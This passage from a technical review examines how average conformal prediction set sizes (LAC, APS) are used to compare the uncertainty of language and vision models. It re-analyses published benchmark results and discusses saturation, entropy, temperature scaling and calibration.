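where K is the number of options, here six. The score rewards small sets and can change the order of two models. On summarisation, Mistral-7B was more accurate than Llama-2-13B (62.2% against 60.1%) but had a lower UAcc (64% against 66%). It can also widen a gap. On MMLU, Qwen-14B's accuracy was 12% higher than Yi-6B's in relative terms, and its UAcc was 28% higher.

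Ye and colleagues wrote UAcc as a percentage, but it can exceed 100%, and Qwen-14B reached 158% on reading comprehension. Under the formula, halving the average set size raises UAcc as much as doubling accuracy does, and nothing in the theory of conformal prediction supports that equivalence. UAcc also depends heavily on the conformal score. For HellaSwag, the published accuracies and set sizes give Qwen-14B a UAcc of 221% with LAC and 74% with APS, compared with 122% and 84% for Yi-6B. Qwen-14B is therefore far ahead with LAC but behind with APS. The published averages, 147% for Qwen-14B and 103% for Yi-6B, hide this reversal and show only that Qwen-14B is clearly ahead. The final version of the paper leaves UAcc out and reports accuracy and set size separately.

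### The four reversals

Ye and colleagues support their first conclusion by highlighting four pairs of models in which the more accurate model has the larger average set. The table below adds the results for each score and the results without the two options that are never correct. Each cell lists the more accurate model first.

| Task | Models and accuracy | Published average | LAC | APS | Without the never-correct options |
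|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Qwen-14B (91.0%), Yi-6B (76.5%) | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 3.03, 2.22 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| MMLU | Qwen-7B (55.2%), Llama-2-7B (45.6%) | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 3.70, 3.35 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B (43.7%), MPT-7B (24.4%) | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.71, 3.55 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| Summarisation | InternLM-7B (34.4%), Falcon-7B (24.7%) | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 4.51, 3.91 | 3.69, 3.77 |

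Three of the reversals, including the one on HellaSwag, disappear when set size is measured with LAC alone. Qwen-14B answers 91% of the HellaSwag questions correctly, so one answer per question is enough for 90% coverage, and its LAC sets contain 1.01 options on average. Its APS sets average three options, but they cover the correct answer 99.2% of the time, against 94.9% for Yi-6B. The two models' APS sizes are therefore measured at different coverage, and the APS difference outweighs the LAC difference when the two are averaged. The MMLU pair follows the same pattern, with APS coverage of 95.0% for Qwen-7B and 92.3% for Llama-2-7B.

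Unequal coverage does not explain the results for the dialogue pair, since both models had coverage between 90.2% and 90.9% with either score. LAC and APS rank the two models differently, and the differences in set size are small compared with the 19-point gap in accuracy. Removing "I don't know" and "None of the above" gives InternLM-7B the smaller average set size, as its average falls to 3.13 while that of MPT-7B rises to 3.75.

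On summarisation, InternLM-7B has larger sets than Falcon-7B with both scores, at almost the same coverage. But its average with LAC is 4.43, and only four options can be correct, so many of its sets must include at least one of the two extra options, which are never correct. Even the procedure described earlier that ignores the question averages only 3.6. InternLM-7B also chose an extra option as its top answer on 4.3% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for Falcon-7B. Without these options, InternLM-7B has the smaller sets, but the difference is small (3.69 against 3.77).

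Leaving out the extra options reverses all four highlighted pairs and also changes comparisons among stronger models. Yi-6B averages 2.36 with the extra options, against 2.16 for Llama-2-70B and 2.15 for DeepSeek-67B, but all three average 1.89 without them. Ye and colleagues kept the options to make the tasks harder and concluded that they did not significantly affect the evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with these results. One could still defend counting the options, because the probability a model gives to "I don't know" may reflect real doubt.

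The paper reports no error bars, but *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* gives a rough idea of the sampling error. It split MMLU at random 100 times, with 5,000 questions for calibration and 5,000 for testing, as in the benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average set size varied by about ±0.01 to ±0.03 from split to split, depending on the conformal method. The published differences for the dialogue and MMLU pairs are 0.04 and 0.06.

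Prompt wording adds more variation. On summarisation with LAC, the average ranged across the three prompts from 2.03 to 2.18 for DeepSeek-67B and from 2.08 to 2.21 for Llama-2-70B. Averaging over three prompts reduces this variation but does not remove it. Leaving out the solved examples can matter even more. It raised the average over the five tasks from 2.16 to 2.72 for Llama-2-70B and lowered it from 1.93 to 1.88 for Yi-34B, so the gap between the two models grew from 0.23 to 0.84.

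### The reversals that remain

Some reversals that Ye and colleagues did not highlight hold up better. On summarisation, Qwen-7B has smaller sets than three more accurate models with LAC, with APS, and without the never-correct options:

| Model | Accuracy | LAC | APS | Without the never-correct options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.6% | 3.45 | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 42.2% | 3.09 | 3.07 | 3.23 |
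| Gemma-7B | 40.8% | 3.17 | 3.05 | 2.96 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.5% | 2.93 | 2.91 | 2.84 |

LAC coverage was within one percentage point for all four models. Among the eleven models in the main comparison, no other pair with an accuracy gap of more than five points stays reversed in all three columns. Even so, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B differ by only 0.09 without the extra options, and the paper doesn't give the coverage of those sets.

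A reversal like this is possible because accuracy counts only the top answer, whereas set size depends on how far down the model's ranking the correct answer tends to fall. Qwen-7B may often rank the wrong summary of the right article first and still rank the correct summary above those of unrelated articles. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A more accurate model can therefore be less certain, as the paper's first conclusion states, but such cases are much rarer than the published averages suggest. On reading comprehension, ranking all eleven models by LAC set size gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

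### Model scale

The second conclusion, that larger models may have larger sets, rests on exceptions to a strong trend toward smaller sets. As the Qwen models grow from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, their published average set size falls from 3.38 to 2.63, 2.17 and then 2.06, while accuracy rises from 42% to 78%. The Llama-2 average falls from 3.09 at 7 billion parameters to 2.16 at 70 billion.

A count of all the steps gives a fuller picture. Ye and colleagues report set sizes for several versions of Qwen, Llama-2, Yi, DeepSeek and Falcon. Moving from each version to the next larger one on each of the five tasks makes 40 comparisons. Average set size falls in 35 of them and rises in five:

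| Step | Task | With all six options | Without the never-correct options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.8B to 7B | MMLU | 3.20 to 3.26 | 3.43 to 2.78 |
| Qwen, 14B to 72B | Reading comprehension | 1.74 to 1.90 | 1.41 to 1.52 |
| Qwen, 14B to 72B | Dialogue | 1.94 to 2.09 | 1.67 to 1.59 |
| Yi, 6B to 34B | HellaSwag | 1.88 to 1.90 | 1.77 to 1.52 |
| Llama-2, 13B to 70B | Summarisation | 2.24 to 2.25 | 2.18 to 2.07 |

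Without the never-correct options, set size falls in 39 of the 40 comparisons. The one remaining rise, from Qwen-14B to Qwen-72B on reading comprehension, probably comes from APS. Qwen-14B's average LAC set size on this task is already 1.00, the minimum once the evaluator has filled the empty sets, so LAC could not have shown Qwen-72B to be more certain. Any excess coverage in Qwen-72B's APS sets would then have raised the average. The paper does not report separate LAC and APS sizes for Qwen-72B, so this explanation is a guess.

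Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale. Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each word or word fragment. It was about as accurate as Qwen-14B (73.7% against 74.0%) and had somewhat smaller sets (2.03 against 2.17). The benchmark was meant to reveal such differences between similarly accurate models, but this difference of 0.14 is within the range of the prompt effects, and the figures again combine LAC with APS.

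### Instruction tuning

To study the third conclusion, Ye and colleagues compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version in two ways. One put the whole question, including the solved examples, into the chat format on which the tuned model had been trained. The other gave the tuned model exactly the same text as the base model. The results differ by family:

| Family | Accuracy after tuning | Average set size after tuning |
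|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Lower in chat format; in the base format, higher for 7B and 13B but lower for 70B | Larger in both formats |
| Yi | Lower in both formats | Larger in both formats |
| DeepSeek | Higher in both formats | Larger in chat format; in the base format, larger for the 7B model only |
| Falcon | Higher in the base format | Larger in both formats |

Where tuning also lowered accuracy, as it did for Yi, larger sets are expected and do not indicate a separate effect on uncertainty. The more interesting cases, in which accuracy and set size both rose, include the two smaller Llama-2 models and the Falcon models in the base format, and both DeepSeek models in the chat format.

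These cases may again reflect the use of APS. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues changed the temperature of InternLM-7B's probabilities, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Making the probabilities more extreme enlarged the APS sets but had little effect on the LAC sets. If instruction tuning makes probabilities more extreme, it would raise the combined average in the same way, even if the model ranked the options no worse. Tuned models might also give more probability to "I don't know", since they have learned to reply as assistants. Ye and colleagues report the tuned models' results only as averages over both scores and all five tasks, with the extra options included, so readers cannot check either explanation. The published results leave this conclusion the most uncertain of the three.

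### Vision-language models

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, applied a similar design to 18 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, medical images and other pictures, set the error rate at 0.1, and reported LAC and APS separately. They also used a third score, based on the gap between the two highest probabilities. As defined in the paper, this score is the same for every option of a question, so each set would contain either all the options or none. The sizes reported for it do not fit that definition, so they are hard to interpret.

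Across models and datasets, accuracy and set size had a correlation of about −0.75. Azad and colleagues concluded that larger models consistently quantify their uncertainty better. Averaged over the six datasets, their results for four families are:

| Model | Accuracy | Size, LAC | Size, APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 41.9% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 49.9% | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 54.3% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
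| InternVL3, 1B | 40.0% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3, 2B | 51.1% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 56.8% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 43.0% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 55.5% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 32.4% | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 35.8% | 4.6 | 4.8 |

With LAC, average set size falls with every increase in model size. With APS, it stays the same for some increases and is larger for the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL than for the 3B version. The 72B model also had higher APS coverage (95.3% against 93.4%), so this exception resembles the ones in the earlier benchmark. The LAC results agree with the trend in Ye and colleagues' tables and don't support the idea that scale often increases uncertainty.

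Azad and colleagues go further and write that models that know more "also know better what they don't know". Average set size cannot establish this, because a model could have small sets on average and still give its smallest sets to the questions it gets wrong.

In one of their comparisons, the more accurate model had larger prediction sets, and unequal coverage cannot explain this. On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, Gemma 3 12B was right 48.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 3B 40.6% of the time. With LAC, Gemma averaged 3.3 options at 88.2% coverage and Qwen averaged 3.1 at 91.5%. Raising Gemma's coverage to match Qwen's would require larger sets and widen the gap. With APS, both models had about 94% coverage, and Gemma averaged 3.9 options while Qwen averaged 3.3.

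Gemma 3 12B had larger sets than Qwen2.5-VL 3B, even though its probabilities looked more certain. Azad and colleagues measured entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. On MMMU, it was 0.19 for Gemma and 1.28 for Qwen. Gemma usually gave nearly all its probability to one option and was wrong about half the time. The correct answer must often have had very little probability, so the threshold had to be low enough to include such options. In this case, large sets are a sign of overconfidence rather than hesitation.

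The evidence for commercial models is much weaker. Most providers do not reveal the probabilities behind an answer, so Azad and colleagues asked three models to state a likelihood for every option. They then compared these stated likelihoods with true probabilities from GPT-4o-mini. The correlation averaged 0.29 over five datasets and was only 0.04 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options. The published results also list the same accuracy and set size for GPT-4o-mini on all six datasets, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the same problem. Since the datasets differ widely in difficulty and number of options, these entries are probably an error and can't be used to rank the models.

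### Newer comparisons and reasoning models

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 report average set sizes for several language models, but mostly to test conformal methods, and few of their figures can be used to rank the models. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) found sets 33% smaller for Llama models than for Vicuna models, but at an error rate of 0.8. This allows the sets to miss the correct answer 80% of the time, so their sizes show little about how uncertain the models are.

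*TECP* (2025) built sets from ten free-text answers sampled for each question. At an error rate of 0.1, the sets contained about nine of the ten answers, with only minor differences between models. The paper takes the similarity as a sign that conformal prediction works with any model. It also means average set size could not be used to distinguish these models, because sets so close to the maximum of ten left little room for differences.

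Figures from separate papers are rarely comparable either. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* reports an average set size of 2.60 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, using RAPS with four options at 95% coverage. The benchmark reports 3.05 for the older Llama-2-7B, using LAC with six options at 90% coverage. Because the methods, option counts and coverage levels differ, the gap between the two figures does not measure progress between Llama generations.

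Reasoning models are also hard to compare by set size because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ye and colleagues read the probabilities of the letters immediately after the question, which would leave out those steps. If an evaluator reads them after the reasoning, one letter usually has nearly all the probability because the text has already settled on an answer. An evaluator could instead run the model many times on each question and use the share of runs that end in each option. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) samples answers this way, 20 for each four-option question and 50 for questions with up to ten options. But it limits each answer to a single word or word fragment, and it tests only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Vicuna families.

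There seems to be no published ranking of reasoning models by average set size, and the closest work measures other things. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recommends larger models and finds medium reasoning effort sufficient, but it studies estimates elicited from models, not sets of answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares small models with large ones, and the same models with different reasoning settings, by how well their confidence matches their accuracy. It cites earlier findings that reasoning often improves this match on reasoning tasks, with more mixed results on factual questions. Those findings do not directly apply to set size, because a model can become better calibrated without needing fewer answers to reach 90% coverage.

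## How set size relates to accuracy and calibration

Models with higher accuracy usually have smaller prediction sets. Fillioux and colleagues found correlations of −0.93 to −0.97 between accuracy and average LAC set size for their 11 vision models on three image datasets. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency among language models answering medical exam questions. When they switched on the "thinking mode" of Qwen models, accuracy rose slightly and LAC sets mostly became slightly smaller.

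Besides accuracy, set size depends on where the correct answer ranks when the top answer is wrong, and on how well the model's probabilities separate easy questions from hard ones.

### Equal accuracy, different set sizes

Suppose models A and B answer questions with four options. On 60% of the questions, each model gives its top option a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, and the top option is always right. On the remaining 40%, each model gives the options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the top option is right half the time. Both models are therefore 80% accurate. When model A is wrong, the correct answer is always its second choice, whereas for model B it is always the last choice.

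At α = 0.1, the sets have to include the correct answer on some of the questions that the model gets wrong. Model A assigns these correct answers a probability of 30%, so LAC includes every option with at least 30%. The sets contain one option on the sure questions and two on the unsure ones, for an average size of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. For model B, the minimum probability is 10%, so the sets contain all four options on the unsure questions and the average size is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2.

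Model C is also right 80% of the time, and its second choice is correct whenever its first is wrong. But it gives every question the same probabilities: 80%, 20%, 0% and 0%. Because these probabilities don't distinguish hard questions from easy ones, all its sets need two options.

| Model | Average size at α = 0.1 | Average size at exactly 90% coverage | The same with sizes assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
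| A | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The sets in the first column of sizes cover every correct answer, because so many questions share the same probabilities that coverage jumps from 80% to 100%. The sets in the next column reach exactly 90% coverage by mixing two thresholds. Those in the last column also reach 90%, but the probabilities don't affect which questions get larger sets. For model A, for example, a random half of the questions get the top two options and the rest get only the top one.

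These columns help to separate the three influences. If no set is empty, each percentage point of coverage beyond the model's accuracy requires at least one extra option per 100 questions. This gives a minimum that depends only on accuracy and coverage:

average set size ≥ 1 + coverage − accuracy.

The minimum average set size is 1.1 for all three models. Random assignment raises the average to 1.5 for model A and 2.5 for model B. The increase is larger for model B because it ranks the correct answer lower. Using the probabilities then reduces the average by 0.3 options for model A and 0.9 for model B, but doesn't reduce it for model C. An evaluator can compute the random-assignment figure for a real model from how often the correct answer is among the model's top one, two, three or more options.

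In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B had similar accuracy on HellaSwag (62.9% and 63.7%), and both had LAC coverage of about 90%, but Mistral-7B's sets averaged 2.36 options and Qwen-7B's averaged 2.02. The minimum average set sizes implied by their accuracies differ by only about 0.01, so almost all of the gap comes from how the models rank the correct answers, how well they separate easy from hard questions, or how they score the two options that are never correct.

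Accuracy and set size can rise together within one model, as they did for GPT-4.1 under some prompts when Machcha and colleagues added an option to abstain. Across models, adding this option generally enlarged the sets more than deleting an important medical detail from the question did. Yet human annotators considered abstaining appropriate in 78% of the cases with deleted details that they checked.

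### Saturation

Once a model's accuracy exceeds 1 − α, its top answers alone reach the target coverage, and the average LAC size no longer distinguishes between good models. Qwen-14B had reached this saturation point when Ye and colleagues tested it on CosmosQA. It answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, and its LAC sets contained 1.00 options on average. Its APS sets averaged 2.47 options, but they included the correct answer 98.8% of the time.

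Even when empty sets are left empty, classifiers with different accuracies can have the same average set size. Dabah and Tirer (2024) tested two classifiers on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 94.6% and 95.3%, in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. At 90% coverage, both had an average LAC set size of 0.91.

Empty sets are also hard to interpret in this situation. Karimi and Samavi (2023), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, consider set size alone unreliable and propose a rescaled measure that treats an empty set as maximum uncertainty. For the more accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, about 9% of the images would be rated maximally uncertain, assuming that no set had more than one category. But the classifier was wrong on only 4.7% of all images, so its top answer was probably right for about half of the images with empty sets.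 For non-empty sets, the measure increases linearly with set size, so it ranks inputs in the same order as set size does.

Current language models score near the ceiling on some widely used multiple-choice tests. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists MMLU accuracies of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in December 2024. Leading models now routinely exceed 90%, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). At α = 0.1, their LAC sets on MMLU would therefore average about one option, regardless of any remaining differences between the models. Set sizes still differed clearly when Ye and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MMLU by sampling 50 answers per question, with GPT-3.5 averaging 3.05 options and GPT-4 averaging 1.65.

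Harder tests, such as MMLU-Pro, take longer to saturate. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and more questions that require reasoning. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) includes it among 13 multiple-choice benchmarks, but compares recent models by accuracy, not by set size.

On an existing test, a smaller α restores some of the difference in set size between models. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 97% and another 93%. At α = 0.1, both need only one answer per question. At α = 0.02, they need averages of at least 1.01 and 1.05 answers per question, and the actual averages may differ by more because some correct answers rank far down the list. *JUCAL* (2026), which develops a method for calibrating classifiers, compares set sizes at 99% coverage on most of its text datasets and at 99.9% on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries.

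Very small error rates require more calibration data. The evaluator needs at least 99 examples to obtain a threshold at α = 0.01, and at least 999 at α = 0.001. Even with 1,000 examples, the threshold at α = 0.01 is the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual questions can change it considerably.

Errors in the answer key can also make set size a less reliable measure of uncertainty. MMLU-Redux is a part of MMLU that was relabelled to correct such errors. Suppose 3% of the recorded answers are wrong and a strong model gives them almost no probability. With α = 0.01, the sets must include most of these wrong answers. This pushes the LAC minimum probability close to zero and enlarges the sets for other questions too, so the model looks uncertain because it disagrees with a faulty key. Choosing α well above the share of faulty labels avoids the problem.

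Large error rates cause saturation among weaker models as well. In *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, most models reached an average set size of one on MMLU and MMLU-Pro at about α = 0.4. The paper recommends this value as a balance between errors and set size, but it is a poor choice for comparing models because their set sizes are nearly equal at that point. Ye and colleagues found the same ranking of three Llama-2 models at every α from 0.05 to 0.3. The two smaller models had average accuracies of 47% and 60%, so single answers could not provide the 70% coverage required even at α = 0.3.

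### Accuracy by set size

An average compares whole models. To check whether set size also identifies the questions a model is likely to get wrong, Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM-7B's MMLU questions by the size of their sets and computed the accuracy of the top answer in each group:

| Set size | Accuracy, LAC | Accuracy, APS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
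| 4 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 13.4% | no such sets |

Accuracy falls as the sets grow, so set size carries information about single questions. The decline is uneven, though. With LAC, accuracy is practically the same at sizes three and four. At size six, it is below the 16.7% expected from guessing randomly among the six options.

For a set with one option, accuracy and coverage are the same. InternLM-7B's single-answer LAC sets therefore missed the correct answer about 20% of the time, twice the 10% error rate the evaluators had chosen. Other sets made up for this with higher coverage, but a user who relied only on the single answers would fall well short of the 90% coverage target. Single-answer APS sets met the target, as expected from a score designed to cover easy and hard questions more equally.

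The number of single-option sets also depends on the conformal method. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* found that 78% of RAPS sets had more than one option, compared with 54% for a method that favours single-option sets, although the average set sizes were almost equal (2.60 and 2.63).

### Set size and entropy

Entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, uses only the model's probabilities p_1, …, p_K:

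H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_K log₂ p_K).

Models A and B in the worked example always output the same probabilities, so they have the same average entropy, 0.88 bits. They also have the same accuracy and the same expected calibration error, 6%. Their prediction sets can still differ in size because set size depends on how much probability each model assigned to the correct answers in the calibration set.

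Confident errors in the calibration set therefore enlarge the sets for all questions. Suppose a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each on every question, for an entropy of only 0.24 bits. If it is wrong 8% of the time, sets with one answer each meet the 90% target. At a 12% error rate, the LAC minimum probability drops to 1% and every set contains all four options, even for questions the model answers correctly. Real probabilities vary more, so the change is usually less abrupt. The large LAC sets of Gemma 3 12B on college-level image questions, described earlier, fit this pattern.

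Ye and colleagues compared conformal set size with entropy for InternLM-7B. They converted entropy into perplexity, 2^H, which ranges from one to the number of options and can be read as a set size. Averaged over the five tasks, the sizes were almost equal, at 3.41 options for conformal prediction and 3.40 for perplexity. But the coverage of the perplexity-based sets varied from 83% on MMLU to 96% on HellaSwag. Conformal prediction used larger sets than perplexity on MMLU (3.49 against 2.89) and smaller ones on HellaSwag (3.28 against 3.97), and its coverage was at least 90% on every task.

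Conformal prediction has an advantage in the comparison with perplexity because it uses labelled examples from each task, whereas perplexity uses none. Ye and colleagues also report a lower average expected calibration error for conformal prediction (8.35%) than for entropy (8.46%) or the highest probability (8.61%), though all three had the same error on MMLU. These differences are too small to establish that set size is a more reliable measure of confidence.

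Entropy and set size can also disagree when the probabilities are correct. Zhang and Bates show that Shannon information, the reduction in entropy from learning something new about the input, equals an average over every possible minimum probability from 0 to 1. The reduction in set size depends mainly on minimum probabilities near the calibrated one, so the evaluator's choice of α determines which part of the range matters most. In a simulation, they compared two pieces of information that reduced entropy almost equally. One reduced set size more at coverage levels above about 60%, and the other reduced it more at lower levels.

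### The temperature experiment

Varying the temperature is another test because it changes a model's apparent confidence without changing its answers. Dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax concentrates the probabilities if T is below one and flattens them if T is above one.

In the InternLM-7B experiment mentioned earlier, Ye and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 10. The coverage and average size of the conformal sets remained fairly stable, but perplexity changed greatly. At low temperatures it implied small sets with poor coverage, and at high temperatures it rose towards the maximum of six options. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents before answering, gives this sensitivity to temperature as one reason for preferring conformal prediction to entropy.

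The stability comes from recomputing the threshold, which shifts with the calibration scores when the temperature changes. With two options, LAC sets are the same at every temperature, because an option's score depends only on the difference between two logits, and dividing all these differences by the same number doesn't change their order. With more options, the order of scores from different questions can change, so the sets can too.

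### Coverage and calibrated probabilities

The two-option case also shows that valid coverage does not imply calibrated probabilities. A model may give every top answer nearly 100% at a low temperature and barely more than 50% at a high one. Its LAC sets and coverage are the same at both temperatures, but its probabilities cannot match the observed frequencies at both.

Coverage would imply calibration only under much stronger conditions. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that one could recover the true probabilities from prediction sets that had exact coverage for every input and every α. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over inputs, so one can't recover the probabilities this way in practice.

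The reverse implication does hold. If the probabilities are correct, adding the most probable options until their total probability reaches 90% needs no conformal threshold. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that calibrated probabilities, or an even weaker condition, are enough.

Calibrated models can still have large sets. Model C is perfectly calibrated because its first choice is right 80% of the time and its second choice 20%, matching the probabilities it assigns them. Model A has a calibration error of 6%, but its sets are smaller because its confidence distinguishes the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

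Even the best possible model needs large sets if the input leaves the answer uncertain. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) gives a lower limit for the average size when no set is empty and α is below one half:

average set size ≥ exp(H(Y|X) − h(α) − α ln(K − 1)).

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of the correct answer given the input, h(α) is the entropy of an event with probability α, and all logarithms are natural. If the exponent is negative, the limit is one. For four equally likely answers and α = 0.1, the limit is exp(1.386 − 0.325 − 0.110), or about 2.6 options. The actual minimum here is 3.6, so the limit can be loose, but better calibration cannot bring the average set size below the limit.

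### Why better calibration can enlarge APS sets

Temperature scaling is a common way to calibrate a classifier. One chooses the temperature that brings the model's probabilities closest to observed frequencies on labelled examples. Most neural networks are overconfident, so the chosen value is usually above one and flattens the probabilities. One might expect better probabilities to produce smaller sets, but Dabah and Tirer found that APS sets usually grew. Their results at 90% coverage were:

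| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | Chosen temperature | LAC, before and after | APS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1.23 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.34, 11.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 1.02 | 2.73, 2.76 | 9.6, 11.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 1.52 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.31, 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 76.1% | 1.47 | 2.13, 2.06 | 4.26, 6.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1.76 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.04, 1.13 |

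Temperature scaling hardly changed LAC set sizes but increased some APS set sizes by more than 70%. On ImageNet, it also reduced the difference in APS set size between the two classifiers from about 3.3 categories to 0.2. The growth was spread across many images rather than concentrated in a few extreme ones. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the sets grew for about a third of the images, stayed the same for about half, and shrank for the rest.

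Suppose a model gives one category 95% on an easy image and splits the remaining 5% equally among 100 others. The APS threshold comes from a harder calibration image, where 20 categories share 93% equally, the correct category is the last of these, and 81 others share the remaining 7%. The threshold is therefore 0.93. If APS adds categories until their total probability reaches this value, the easy image needs only one.

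At a temperature of 1.5, the probabilities of the hard image's 20 leading categories add up to 78%, so the threshold falls to 0.78. But the probability of the easy image's top category falls much further, from 95% to 61%. The other 100 categories now have about 0.4% each, and APS has to add 44 of them to reach 0.78, so the set grows from one category to 45. LAC still returns one, because each of these small probabilities is far below that of the correct category in the hard image. Probabilities are less even in real images, so the set grows less on average.

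Dabah and Tirer prove that a higher temperature lowers the APS threshold. They argue that the sets still grow because temperature affects typical images more than the hard ones that determine the threshold, but they prove this difference only for small changes in the probabilities. They also show that temperature affects coverage only through images that the model misclassifies, which helps explain the small changes on CIFAR-10.

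The larger sets can bring coverage of individual classes closer to 90%. When Dabah and Tirer applied temperature scaling to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with APS, the average deviation from 90% fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points among the 5% of classes that deviated most. They therefore recommend using one temperature to report calibrated probabilities and, if necessary, another to build the sets.

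Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same effect with other calibration methods. They applied six methods to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, two of them during training. All six lowered the expected calibration error, from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%. They also enlarged the APS sets, from 4.9 categories to between 6.7 and 12.5, while coverage stayed at 90%. LAC sets showed no clear pattern. The paper's theorem for APS gives an upper limit on average set size that falls as the temperature falls. This supports the observation but does not prove that the average itself must fall.

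Small calibration adjustments can also change set size. Fillioux and colleagues used a temperature of 1.1 to reduce the calibration error of the vision model DINOv2-B from 2.9% to 1.8%. Its average APS set size rose from 7.5 to 10.5, while its LAC set size stayed at 1.36. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a smaller APS increase, from 2.29 to 2.50, and notes that the effect depends on whether calibration flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

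*Sorted adaptive prediction sets* (SAPS) behave differently from APS sets. The SAPS score uses the highest probability and the rank of each option, but ignores the probabilities of the lower-ranked options. In *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023), the temperature with the lowest calibration error, 1.3, also produced the smallest SAPS sets. This fits the explanation that APS sets grow because flattening the probabilities gives more weight to the many unlikely options.

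Ye and colleagues found that InternLM-7B's APS sets grew when they lowered the temperature, which appears to contradict these results. But they used unrandomised APS, whose threshold rises as the probabilities become sharper, while Dabah and Tirer, and Xi and colleagues, used the randomised version. There were also only six answer options, so raising the temperature could spread probability over only a few unlikely answers. These differences probably explain why set size changed in the opposite direction, although no experiment has isolated them.

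Temperature can even reverse a ranking of models by set size. Xi and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each of six ImageNet classifiers to make their APS sets small. Before this tuning, a vision transformer had the largest average set size, 14.6 categories. At a temperature of 0.52 it had the smallest, 2.3, although it still ranked the categories for each image in the same order. Using the same temperature for every model does not solve the problem, because models differ in how sharp their probabilities are to begin with. LAC set sizes are less sensitive to temperature, so they are a safer basis for comparing models.

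## Comparing tasks and subjects by average set size

Evaluators also compare one model's average set size across tasks, for example to find out whether the model is less certain about law than about medicine. The score, temperature and target coverage can stay the same, but the questions differ, and so do the number of options, the plausibility of the wrong ones, the share of recorded answers that are faulty or disputable, and usually the conformal threshold. Each of these differences can alter the average set size.

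### The number of options

A set of two options out of four and a set of two out of 1,000 both leave the user with a choice between two answers. But the first set rules out two options and the second rules out 998. At 90% coverage, a procedure that ignores the question needs an average of 3.6 options out of four, or 900 out of 1,000. The usual ways of normalising an average set size of two give these values:

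| Measure | 2 of 4 | 2 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-2 logarithm of size | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of size divided by logarithm of K | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Share of the options | 50% | 0.2% |
| Size relative to guessing at 90% coverage | 56% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a wrong option enters, at 90% coverage | 37% | 0.1% |

The plain logarithm measures how much choice remains for the user, and the other rows measure how far the model has narrowed the options. Size relative to guessing is the share of options divided by the coverage, so at equal coverage these two measures always rank tasks in the same order. Both are flawed because a model that returns exactly one option for every question gets a share of 25% with four options and 0.1% with 1,000.

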